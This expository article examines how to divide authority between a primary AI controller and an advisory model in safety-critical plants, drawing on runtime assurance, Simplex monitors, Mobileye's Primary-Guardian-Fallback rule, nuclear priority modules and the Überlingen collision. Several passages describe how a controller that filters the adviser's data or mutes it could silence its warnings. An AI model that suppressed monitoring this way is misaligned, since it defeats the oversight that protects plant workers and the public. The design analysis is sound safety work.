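# How Much Authority to Give a Primary AI Controller over a Subordinate Advisory Model

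## The primary controller, the advisory model and the powers to divide between them

Some automated systems use two AI models. The primary controller issues the commands that normally reach the machinery. The advisory model analyses the situation and gives warnings, but does not normally command anything. The designer must decide how much authority each model gets, meaning what it may do or change without another's approval. This question becomes pressing when the advisory model warns of danger but the controller carries on as before, and there may be only minutes to find out which is right.

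Much of the vocabulary comes from control engineering. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called runtime assurance, which pairs a high-performance primary controller with a simpler backup, also called a fallback controller. Engineers may be unable to verify the primary controller in full, but the backup always has a safe response ready. An arbiter determines which of several commands the machinery carries out. When a monitor detects a violation, control switches to the backup, whereas a warning from an advisory model has only the effect its designers gave it, which may be none.

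The fallback controller's job is to reach or hold a safe state, a condition that contains the hazard, such as standstill or reduced power. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, defines it as the "state of the process when safety is achieved". This definition leaves the condition open, since the right one depends on the process. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state*, a page for plant engineers, notes that some safe states exist only while the process keeps running. A fixed-wing aircraft, for example, cannot stop in flight, and Hobbs and colleagues give a circling flight path as its equivalent of stopping.

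Hobbs and colleagues call a system safety-critical when its failure would cause loss of life, damage to property or other unacceptable harm, such as harm to the environment. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes high-stakes systems as having severe consequences, uncertainty or time pressure, and little chance to reverse an error. Irreversibility makes the division of authority matter so much, because if an operator could undo a bad command at leisure, it would hardly matter which model had issued it.

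### An illustrative plant

Consider a factory that makes a chemical in a large closed vessel. The reaction gives off heat, and a pump drives coolant through a jacket around the vessel to carry it away. The primary controller sets the pump speed and the coolant valves, which it learned to do by trial and error on a simulator. The advisory model is a language model that reads months of sensor history (vibration, motor current, coolant flow) and the technicians' maintenance notes, and warns when the pump seems about to fail. A human operator sits in the control room.

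The fallback controller follows fixed rules. It shuts off the feed of raw material, starts the emergency cooling and, if the temperature still climbs, injects a substance that stops the reaction. An arbiter passes the primary controller's commands to the equipment until the conditions for switching to the fallback are met. In the safe state, the feed is off, the coolant is flowing and the temperature is under control. Cutting all power would be a mistake because the vessel would keep heating without its coolant.

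The danger is thermal runaway, which begins when the reaction produces more heat than the cooling removes. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains the mechanism. The surplus heat warms the mixture and speeds up the reaction, which then produces even more heat. Heat production roughly doubles with every 10 °C, so a rise of 30 °C means about eight times as much heat, while the rate of heat removal increases only linearly with temperature.

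At T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, on December 19, 2007, a reactor burst at 1:33 pm, ten minutes after an operator had a colleague telephone the company's owners to report a cooling problem. The explosion killed four people and injured 32, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The Board found that the company had not recognised the runaway hazard, that a single fault could disable the cooling, and that the relief system could not have vented the pressure. Better warnings alone would not have fixed the last two defects. More recently, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) determined that a runaway reaction killed two workers at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2024.

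The plant is invented, but both of its models have real counterparts. A learned controller from the Japanese firm Yokogawa has run a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa. Operators had previously adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. For its first six months on the real process, the model only recommended settings, which operators reviewed and typed in if they accepted them. The plant then let it act directly, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) still active. So a model can move from adviser to controller largely through people changing what they permit it to do. Yokogawa (2022) lists both roles among its products, along with an intermediate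 one in which the AI sets targets for conventional controllers.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for testing the advice that language models give in process plants. One of its examples is loss of cooling in a heat-producing reactor.

### Five separable powers

Authority in the reactor plant consists of at least five powers: to command the machinery, to reject advice, to choose what the adviser sees, to mute or reconfigure the adviser, and to decide whether the adviser's warning reaches a person. This is an analytical division, and a real plant may divide them differently. Organisations already split powers of this kind among people. In the air-traffic example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, controllers may accept, override or modify an AI recommendation, while supervisors decide whether the AI system runs.

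The most visible power is the power to command the machinery. In the reactor plant, the primary controller normally holds it, and the fallback controller holds it after the arbiter switches control to it. The adviser has none of this power by default, although a designer could grant it a narrow part, such as permission to start a standby pump.

A product from the AI company Anthropic makes the same split. *The advisor strategy* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a smaller model, the executor, that carries out a task such as writing code and consults a larger model when stuck. The larger model returns "a plan, a correction, or a stop signal". It cannot use tools, so a stop signal takes effect only if the executor acts on it.

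That leaves the executor with the power to reject advice. Suppose the reactor's advisory model warns that the pump bearing is failing and recommends a lower load within the hour, and the controller keeps the load where it was. If the controller can do this freely and nobody else receives the warning, the adviser has influence only when the controller already agrees with it. Designers can instead attach conditions to this power or give it to the operator. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* suggests instructions that attach conditions. The executor should give the advice serious weight and depart from it when a step fails in practice or when direct evidence contradicts a specific claim. If its own data conflict with the advice, it should raise the conflict with the adviser once more before choosing. These are written instructions to a language model, and the mechanism does not enforce them.

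Control over what the adviser sees is easier to overlook. Suppose the reactor's controller prepares the adviser's input and passes on only a summary of the last hour's temperatures. The adviser's input then omits a slow rise in pump vibration over three weeks and a technician's note about an odd noise. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a summary made for temperature control leaves out whatever temperature control does not use. Giving the adviser direct, read-only access to the sensors and the maintenance database would take this power away from the controller.

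Anthropic's tool partly limits the executor's control over what the adviser sees. The executor chooses when to ask, but the server sends the adviser the full conversation record and leaves out anything the executor writes in the request itself. The record still depends on what the executor has looked up so far, and an adviser without tools cannot open a file that the executor ignored.

Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* groups muting with bypass, override, defeat, disable, force and inhibit as ways to prevent a safety function from running, and describes a bypass as sometimes necessary. In the reactor plant, technicians who strip down the pump will cause abnormal readings all afternoon, so somebody has to be able to silence the warnings. If the controller has that power, it can also silence the adviser during a disagreement. Reconfiguring the adviser can have the same effect less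 conspicuously, through a higher threshold for warnings, new instructions or longer gaps between analyses.

When an adviser speaks only if asked, the controller determines how much advice it gets. Anthropic found that reminding its small Haiku 4.5 model to consult the adviser, if it had not already done so, raised the share of tasks it completed by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder slightly lowered the results of the larger Opus models. The right amount of consultation evidently depends on the model acting as controller, which is a reason to measure it before letting the controller decide when to consult.

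The designer must also decide who receives the adviser's warning. The reactor's adviser could send its message to the controller only, to the operator's screen as well, or to the maintenance engineer's phone. If the controller filters the messages, the operator may first learn of the pump problem from a high-temperature alarm. If every message goes through, the operator may stop reading them. In Anthropic's tool, who can see the advice depends on the adviser model. The newest Opus model returns its advice encrypted, so the executor can read it but the customer's software cannot. A developer who wants people to see the advice has to pick an adviser that returns plain text, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

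These powers interact. A plant's manual may authorize the adviser to trigger the fallback controller, but if the primary controller selects the adviser's data and can mute the adviser, it can largely prevent the adviser from using that power. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security risks from AI in critical infrastructure, makes the related observation that nominal authority may not bring effective control during incidents.

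### The two errors and how to count them

A system that receives warnings can ignore a true one, which in the reactor may lead to a runaway, or act on a false one, stopping the feed and spoiling a batch when the pump is sound. Measures that reduce one error tend to increase the other, since a controller that acts on every warning will also act on the false ones.

False alarms can also make people stop using a safety system. Hobbs and colleagues discuss Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighter aircraft that takes over and pulls up when a crash into the ground is imminent. One pilot thought a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and they would then lose its protection against real crashes too. With lift doors, more false alarms are acceptable, because failing to detect a person in the doorway is far worse than reopening the doors unnecessarily. Larwood and colleagues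 use an invented air-traffic case to show that if an AI's recommendations are too hard to understand in time, some controllers will stop looking at them and others will follow them without understanding them.

The detection rate of a source of warnings is the share of real hazards it warns about. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations in which it gives a warning. The base rate is how often the hazard is present, whether or not there is a warning. The counts below are made up and cover 1,000 shifts at the reactor.

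| | Pump about to fail | Pump sound | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No warning | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| All shifts | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is 99 out of 990, or 10%. The base rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of warnings that are false, which in this table is 99 out of 108, or about 92%. The two rates differ so widely because sound pumps are much more common than failing ones.

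### Why the more capable model should not always decide

A more capable model can improve results without having the last word. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic's Haiku model scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% when it stayed in charge but had the larger Opus model as its adviser.

Weaker models can also give useful advice to stronger ones. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to advise larger ones on particular tasks. On tax calculations, a trained adviser raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%. Before training, the adviser lowered the accuracy of the older GPT-4.1 mini from 64.8% to 52.0%. The test set had only 25 problems, all from the easiest level, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, training for the task made a large difference, and general capability would have been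 a poor way to judge which model's advice was worth having.

The model that reasons best may not have the best evidence. If a maintenance note records that a technician fitted the wrong bearing, an adviser with access to the note has information that cannot be inferred from coolant temperature. But the controller has the current flow reading, which the adviser may receive late. A correct diagnosis also does not settle what to do. Misra and colleagues stress that a model may correctly identify a loss of cooling and still recommend an action that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow measurement or comes too late.

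Independence also matters. If both models rely on the same faulty flow meter, the stronger one can make the same mistake as the weaker one, so their agreement is poor evidence that the pump is sound. A modest model with its own vibration sensor might detect a fault that both miss.

Reaction time can matter more than all of this. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude and an instructor shouted over the radio, but Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft with its single preset manoeuvre. The instructor understood the situation but could not move the controls. When an executor consults Anthropic's adviser, its output pauses until the answer arrives, but a reactor goes on heating in the meantime. A slow and thorough adviser is no handicap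 when a bearing is wearing out over weeks, but when a pump has just stopped, the simple fallback rules may be the only part of the plant quick enough to help.

The balance among these considerations can shift within an hour if a sensor fails or the temperature starts to climb. In Misra and colleagues' framework, a model's authority can only narrow during an episode, for example because the evidence has degraded. It cannot widen, even if the model flags broader action as necessary.

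## How the system chooses between conflicting commands

When the primary controller and the fallback controller send different commands to the same valve, the arbiter needs a rule for choosing between them. Some rules depend on the state of the machinery and leave the primary in control as long as the fallback could still bring the machinery back to safety. Others depend only on where a command comes from, so that a shutdown order from a safety system overrides an order from any other source.

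### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture is the best-known rule based on the state of the machinery. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes its original form, which combines an untrusted primary controller, a trusted fallback controller, and a trusted decision module that monitors the system and chooses between the two controllers. Engineers verify the fallback controller and decision module in advance, so the safety argument does not rely on the primary controller.

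In each control cycle, which may last a fraction of a second, the design works like this:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would produce.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from the predicted state.
4. If it could, the arbiter passes the command to the machinery. If it could not, the fallback controller takes over from the present state, which passed the same check one cycle earlier.

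The states that pass this check form the recoverable set, which is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a monitor checking only whether the next state is safe would often react too late, because physical systems have inertia.

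A braking calculation shows where the edge of the recoverable set lies. A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback controller can brake at 6 m/s². Sensing, deciding and applying the brakes take 0.3 seconds, during which the car holds its speed. The car covers 20 × 0.3 = 6 m during this delay and 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33.3 m while braking, so the system must switch to the fallback controller at least 39.3 m from the obstacle. If it switches at 38 m, the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s.

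The car is in the recoverable set if its distance from the obstacle is at least *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay and *a* is the braking rate. This limit is about 11 m at 10 m/s and about 145 m at 40 m/s, so a monitor that checked only distance would be wrong at most speeds. The formula assumes that the primary does not accelerate the car during the delay. If the primary could accelerate it at 3 m/s² in that time, the limit at 20 m/s would rise to about 42.5 m.

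The factory reactor has a similar limit. Suppose that the reaction produces 100 kW of heat at 80 °C, that this doubles with every 10 °C, and that the emergency cooling can remove at most 300 kW. At about 96 °C the reaction produces as much heat as the cooling can remove, and above that the fallback controller can't bring the temperature down by cooling alone. If the cooling valves need a minute to open and the mixture warms by 3 °C in that minute, the arbiter has to switch to the fallback controller at about 93 °C. The vessel itself might tolerate 120 °C, but a monitor set to that temperature would trigger the switch too late for the cooling to stop the reactor from heating further.

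Engineers rarely know the recoverable set exactly. Overestimating it is dangerous, while underestimating it makes the arbiter switch when the primary could safely have stayed in command. If the car's designers assume a wet road and a braking rate of 4 m/s², the switch comes at 56 m, 17 m earlier than a dry road requires. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce these early switches for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. They calculate in advance which states the fallback can recover from at each degree of bend in the path. While the robot is moving, the monitor uses only the results for the bends just ahead. They also provide several fallback controllers, and the primary keeps command if any of them could rescue the robot. The decision takes 0.028 milliseconds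 on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

*SafetyNet* (2021) describes a self-driving system in which a fallback layer checks the path proposed by a learned planner and substitutes a safer one when necessary. The layer usually intervened when the proposed path left the drivable surface, came too close to other road users or required impossible steering. In simulation, it reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased passive behaviour by 29.5% because the car drove more conservatively.

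The design is still a model for newer systems. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a Simplex layer for machines that use large language or vision models. In their scheme, the models help interpret the scene and plan but do not control the machine directly.

### Handing control back

The fallback controller usually puts the machinery's safety ahead of its job, so the primary should get control back at some point. But if the arbiter returns control as soon as the system re-enters the recoverable set, the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the obstacle ahead of the car is a van that starts to move off. Once the gap is slightly larger than the car needs, the arbiter returns control to the primary, which speeds up. The gap is soon too small again, and the fallback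 takes over. Chattering makes the ride jerky and wears out the actuators, the devices that move the machinery.

The remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for keeping it. For the car, the arbiter might take over at the braking limit but return control only when the gap is 50% longer than that. Jäger and colleagues do this with a number that measures how far the robot is from its intended position and heading. Their fallback controller reduces this number, and control returns only when it has fallen to a set fraction of its value at the edge of a small inner zone where they prove stability.

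In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, NASA's preliminary recommendations for civil aviation, Brat and Pai (2023) likewise ask that switching not introduce instability. They compare this with a requirement in the industry standard ASTM F3269-21 that designers deal with the timing and jolts of each changeover. The standard also requires that exactly one source supply the output at any moment, so the machinery never receives a mixture of two controllers' commands.

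A condition based on the state alone does not address the cause of the primary's problem. If the reactor's primary controller has learned a bad response to a worn pump, it will raise the temperature again once it regains control, and the two controllers may keep alternating. A plant could require an operator's consent after a second takeover. Brat and Pai recommend recording the monitor's data for later analysis, which would at least let engineers see the pattern.

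### What Black-Box Simplex changes

The original design needs a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. A standard calculation can produce one when the equations of motion are linear and the limits are simple, but Mehmood and colleagues note that no direct method exists for other systems. Their Black-Box Simplex design removes the requirement by having the decision module check one concrete plan at a time, so both controllers may be unverified.

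In this design, the fallback controller produces a sequence of commands, which must begin with the command the primary just proposed and end in something the system can safely repeat forever, such as staying parked. The decision module simulates the sequence or, where disturbances matter, calculates every state it might lead to. If the sequence is safe throughout, it replaces the module's stored plan. Otherwise, the module keeps the old plan. Either way, the machinery then carries out the next command in the stored plan.

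With no delay, the car in the earlier example needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. It is 36 m from the obstacle, and the primary proposes another tenth of a second at the same speed. The fallback turns this into a plan to drive on for 2 m and then brake to a halt. That leaves 34 m for braking, so the module accepts the plan and the car drives on. At 34 m the primary makes the same proposal. The new plan would leave only 32 m, so the module rejects it and continues with the stored plan, whose next command is to brake. The car stops 0.7 m from the obstacle.

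The proof of safety follows the same reasoning. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces each plan only with another safe one. Every command therefore comes from a plan that remains safe to the end, whatever the two controllers propose. If a controller crashes or the check takes too long, the module continues with its current plan.

A module could be safe by rejecting everything, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. Under this theorem, the primary keeps control throughout if three conditions hold: all its commands lead to recoverable states, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. They tested the design on simulated groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. In one scenario, two aircraft collided when the networks controlled them without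 the decision module. With the module in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle in a roundabout-like pattern while staying 1,500 feet apart.

The drawback is that the module must finish a new check in every cycle, and Jäger and colleagues warn that small onboard computers may miss this deadline. A missed deadline need not cause an accident, because the stored plan is safe, but a module that often misses deadlines will keep interrupting the primary controller.

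### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule

Unlike Simplex, which relies on proof, Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, relies on simultaneous failures being rare. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by its chief executive, Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, starts with a car that has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner). If the three disagree about whether to brake hard, the car can follow the majority. But there may be no majority when a question has many possible answers. For example, three systems estimating where the lane runs may give three slightly different lines.

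In the proposed solution, the Primary estimates where the lane runs, the Guardian checks whether that estimate is valid, and the Fallback makes its own estimate. The car uses the Primary's estimate if the Guardian accepts it and the Fallback's if not.

Suppose that each part fails with probability at most *e* and that the failures are independent. A failure of the Guardian means that it accepts a bad estimate or rejects a good one. One failure alone does no harm. If only the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its estimate and the Fallback supplies a good one. If only the Guardian is wrong, it rejects a good estimate and the car uses another good one. If only the Fallback is wrong, the car never uses its answer. Harm requires one of these pairs of failures:

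| Parts that fail together | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Primary and Guardian | The Guardian accepts a bad estimate | at most *e*² |
| Primary and Fallback | The Guardian rejects a bad estimate, but the replacement is bad too | at most *e*² |
| Guardian and Fallback | The Guardian rejects a good estimate in favour of a bad one | at most *e*² |

The whole system therefore fails with probability at most 3*e*². The factor of 3 comes from counting the pairs; Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state only that the error is of the order of *e*². With *e* = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 cases, the bound is three failures in 100 million. A single part would fail more than 3,000 times as often.

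This arithmetic matters because very low failure rates are almost impossible to demonstrate directly. An earlier Mobileye paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), considers a target of fewer than one dangerous sensing error per billion hours. Testing for it would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. If the 3*e*² bound applies, each part needs a failure rate of only about one in 55,000 hours, which a test fleet can check. But this test would not show that the parts fail independently. If a single cause, such as glare, disabled all three parts in one case in a million, it would add a failure probability more than 30 times the 0.00000003 in the example above.

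According to the 2017 paper, a false alarm can cause an accident if it makes the car brake hard with another vehicle close behind. In a design whose fallback is an emergency stop, every false alarm stops the machine. The Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule reduces this risk because a false alarm from the Guardian only replaces one usable estimate with another.

### Command priority in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers often choose between conflicting commands according to which system sent them. *DI&C-ISG-04* (2009), guidance on digital control systems from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a device called a priority module that does this. The module sits just before a pump motor or valve, receives commands from safety and non-safety systems, and passes on the one with the highest priority. A safety command that moves the equipment to its safe state must override all others.

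In the factory reactor, such a module would sit at the coolant valve. If the primary controller ordered the valve to close while the fallback ordered it to open, the valve would open. The module would not need to predict the temperature or judge which controller had reasoned better. The weakness of this approach is that it also gives priority to mistaken safety commands. The NRC therefore requires the plant's safety analysis to cover equipment that operates when it should not.

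Some equipment has no single safe state. The NRC's example is a valve in an emergency water line that must be open in some circumstances and closed in others, so a fixed ranking of "open" over "close" would sometimes be wrong. Under the guidance, the plant's designers choose the ranking for such equipment and must explain it in detail for specialists to review.

The NRC wants the module simple enough to test completely. Testers should apply every possible combination of inputs, and every possible sequence if the module's response depends on past events, or justify what they leave out. A module with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 combinations, which a test rig can run through quickly, but one with 30 has more than a billion. Nobody could test a language model this way, because its possible inputs include every text that fits in its context window.

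Separation protects the module from faults elsewhere. Backup commands from a different kind of system should join the circuit after the main digital system, so that a software fault in the main system cannot block them. The module's program should be impossible to change while the module is installed. A control station outside the safety system can send commands only through the module and cannot suppress a safety function. It can bypass a safety function only if the affected part of the safety system has itself determined that the bypass is acceptable. If cancelling a safety command takes human judgement, nobody may cancel it from outside the safety system, because nothing would check for an accidental or mistaken cancellation.

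The first version of the guidance, *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues* (2007), explains why the safety system should be kept this simple. Extra functions make it more complex and so more likely to contain errors. The NRC therefore wanted functions not needed for safety to run elsewhere, even if they improve reliability. Its example is software that compares readings from sensors in different parts of the plant, which is useful but could let one part interfere with another if it ran inside the safety system. By this reasoning, an advisory model that looks for odd patterns across sensors also belongs outside the safety system, because it does much the same work.

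The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls* lists the 2009 text as closed and incorporated into Regulatory Guide 1.152, Revision 4, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (July 2023). The NRC's February 2023 draft of the revision endorses most of an engineering standard, IEEE 7-4.3.2-2016, and emphasises predictable behaviour, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Regulatory guides describe acceptable methods, and a plant may use others if it can justify them.

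### Two advisers without a clear ranking: Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) published its report in May 2004. Both crews had received instructions that would have separated the aircraft. The Tupolev's crew had also received a conflicting instruction that would not have separated them, and had no clear rule for which to follow.

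A Tupolev and a Boeing were at the same altitude on crossing paths. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance devices, called TCAS, commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. These devices exchange signals so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and the controller, who did not know about the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's co-pilot said that TCAS was commanding a climb, but the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS commands.

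The BFU listed the controller's late reaction and the crew's decision to go against TCAS among the immediate causes. It also found that international regulations, national regulations and the manuals of manufacturers and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory about TCAS. The Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the more important protection and TCAS as an additional aid, although it also warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command.

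In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS command immediately, even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the command. Once a pilot reports a TCAS command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

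The rule gives priority to the source with the better information for avoiding a collision. TCAS updates about once a second and coordinates both aircraft, whereas a controller works from a slower radar picture and must speak to each crew in turn. The controller keeps authority over everything else. A fixed rule is especially valuable here because each crew's safety depends on what the other does. The Boeing's descent was safe only if the Tupolev climbed. A crew that weighed up the two sources each time might sometimes choose well, but the other crew could not rely on it.

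The equivalent mistake in an AI system would be to let two models instruct the same controller without stating which one prevails. Suppose the reactor's advisory model calls for a lower load while a scheduling system calls for a higher one. If the written instructions only tell the controller to take both seriously, it has no clear rule for choosing between them, much like the Tupolev's crew.

### What the guarantees assume

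The proofs behind these designs apply to a mathematical model of the machinery. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees are invalid if the real machinery differs significantly from that model. For example, the car's monitor might assume braking at 6 m/s² when a wet road allows only 4 m/s². It would then switch at 39.3 m as designed, but the car would hit the obstacle at 11.5 m/s, or about 42 km/h. Black-Box Simplex has the same weakness, because its decision module would approve plans that the brakes could not carry out. Designers can allow for a range of braking rates, but then the monitor will switch earlier on dry roads.

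Jäger and colleagues tested their guarantee in simulation and on a physical robot. In a simulation that used the same equations as their calculations, the monitor needed to look only one step ahead. They then used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead it had to look when the robot behaved less ideally, and tests on the physical robot confirmed that the result was approximately correct.

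The monitor also needs accurate information about the present state. A reactor's monitor may need only a few dependable thermometers, but a car's must recognise obstacles, which is one of the hardest parts of driving. *Certified Control* argues that the classic runtime monitor is insufficient for autonomous vehicles, because a simple monitor may not perceive enough and one with its own elaborate perception is hard to verify. The paper instead has the primary controller supply evidence that its command is safe, such as laser measurements of a clear road, and a small monitor checks only that evidence. Its tests covered obstacle detection and lane following, in simulation and on a physical racecar. Falsified inputs can still mislead any monitor.

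A fallback that worked in the past may fail when it is needed. A reactor's emergency cooling, for example, is useless if its valve has seized or if it shares the main pump's failed power supply. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the fallback can take over safely from any state in which the monitor might activate it. Testing it only from normal operation would not be enough, since it usually takes over when conditions are already bad. They also recommend that a failure that disables the primary should not disable the monitor or the fallback.

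Every step has a limited time to finish. The 0.3 seconds in the braking example must cover the slowest case the designers intend to handle, not the average. If the monitor had to wait another two seconds for a language model's output, the limit at 20 m/s would rise from 39 m to about 79 m, and the fallback would control the vehicle for much of ordinary driving. A slow adviser can still help by changing the monitor's assumptions, for example by reporting in the morning that the brakes are worn.

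### A bound with measured error rates

When a monitor is itself a learned model, nobody can assume that it is always right. Designers can instead measure its errors and calculate what they imply for the whole system. Let *p* be the probability that the primary's command is unsafe, *m* the share of unsafe commands that the monitor misses, *a* its false-alarm rate, and *f* the probability that the fallback fails after taking over. The system can then fail if:

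- the command is unsafe and the monitor misses it, with probability *pm*;
- the command is unsafe, the monitor catches it and the fallback fails, with probability at most *pf*;
- the command is safe, the monitor rejects it anyway and the fallback fails, with probability at most *af*.

The total is at most *pm* + *pf* + *af*. If each of the four rates is at most *e*, the total is at most 3*e*², so Mobileye's bound is a special case.

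Suppose that one command in 1,000 is unsafe, the monitor misses 1% of these, its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, and the fallback fails once in 10,000 takeovers. The bound is then 0.00001 + 0.0000001 + 0.0000001, or about one failure in 98,000 commands, compared with one in 1,000 without the monitor. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from unsafe commands that the monitor misses, so halving the miss rate would almost halve the total, while a perfect fallback would hardly reduce it. About half of all takeovers would be unnecessary, a drawback that the bound does not include.

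The quality of the primary still matters in this calculation, because *p* multiplies the miss rate. This supports Brat and Pai's view that the primary must go through its own assurance process even with a monitor in place. ASTM F3269-21 differs in promoting runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through the traditional approval process, though it warns against using it to make up for poor design.

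The measured rates are uncertain. If a monitor detects all of 300 staged dangers, its true miss rate could still be close to 1%, since a monitor with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 staged dangers with no misses. The staged dangers must also resemble the ones that the primary causes. If the monitor tends to miss the same situations that the primary mishandles, its miss rate will be higher in service than in the test.

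## How much an advisory model may change

Engineers can build all of these arbiters without an advisory model. If they add one, they must decide how much its warnings can change what the primary controller does. The model could do as little as write notes that nobody has to read, or as much as start a pump itself.

### Five grades of influence

The table orders five grades from least to most influence, using the factory reactor and its worn pump.

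| Grade | Example in the reactor plant | What a wrong adviser can cause | What a right adviser can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged comment | Writes "bearing wear likely" in the maintenance log | A wasted inspection | A failure that is still days away, if somebody reads the log |
| Message the controller must answer | The controller must accept the warning or give a reason against it | Lost time, or a needless change if the controller accepts | A hazard that the controller had overlooked |
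| Change to the controller's priorities | Cooling margin counts for more and output for less | Low output for as long as the change lasts | A slow build-up of danger, even if the controller never identifies the cause |
| Veto | Blocks any increase in load | A delayed batch, or the loss of a command that the plant needed | A dangerous command that the controller was about to send |
| Limited action of its own | Starts the standby pump | Wear on the equipment, or a new hazard if the action is badly chosen | Harm from a controller that does nothing |

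A logged comment has no effect until somebody reads it. If a technician reads the log once a day, and a pump fails six hours after the adviser's comment, the technician has a one in four chance of seeing the comment before the failure, assuming it is equally likely to come at any hour. A daily reading is quick enough for a bearing that takes three weeks to wear out.

A duty to answer is enforceable only if failing to answer has a consequence. In the reactor, software outside the controller could pass a message to the operator if it goes unanswered for five minutes. The designers also have to define what counts as an answer. It should include readings the operator can check, such as "vibration is normal and coolant flow is steady", rather than just "received".

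An adviser can change the controller's priorities by adjusting the score the controller uses to compare its options. Suppose the reactor can run at 100%, 80% or 60% load, and the controller scores each option as its output minus a penalty for running close to the cooling limit. The penalties are 30, 12 and 4, so the scores are 70, 68 and 56, and the controller picks full load. If the adviser doubles the weight of the penalty, the scores become 40, 56 and 52, and the controller picks 80%. At five times the weight, it would pick 60%. The adviser changes only the weight, so a cap on the weight limits its influence. If the weight can at most double, even an adviser that is completely wrong cannot push the load below 80%.

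The designers must list the commands that the adviser can veto. Blocking an increase in the reactor's feed is usually safe, but blocking an order to open the coolant valve could cause the runaway that the adviser should prevent. The designers must also specify whether, after a veto, the machinery continues with its last command or the fallback controller takes over. An adviser with a broad enough veto is in effect a controller, because it can select one of three options by blocking the other two.

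Any action the adviser may take on its own needs a stated size and duration, and a limit on how often the adviser may repeat it. In the earlier count of 1,000 shifts, an adviser that started the standby pump at every warning would back up nine of the ten failing pumps and start the standby needlessly 99 times. If every warning triggered the fallback controller instead, the 99 false warnings would stop 99 sound batches.

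The ranking is approximate because an adviser's influence depends on scope as well as grade. An adviser that can halve the plant's output through its priorities has more influence over the day's production than one that can start a single spare pump.

### Slow advisers in self-driving cars

Mobileye and the robotaxi company Waymo have both described designs that pair a fast controller with a slow adviser. In both, the adviser is a vision-language model, which interprets camera images using some of a language model's general knowledge.

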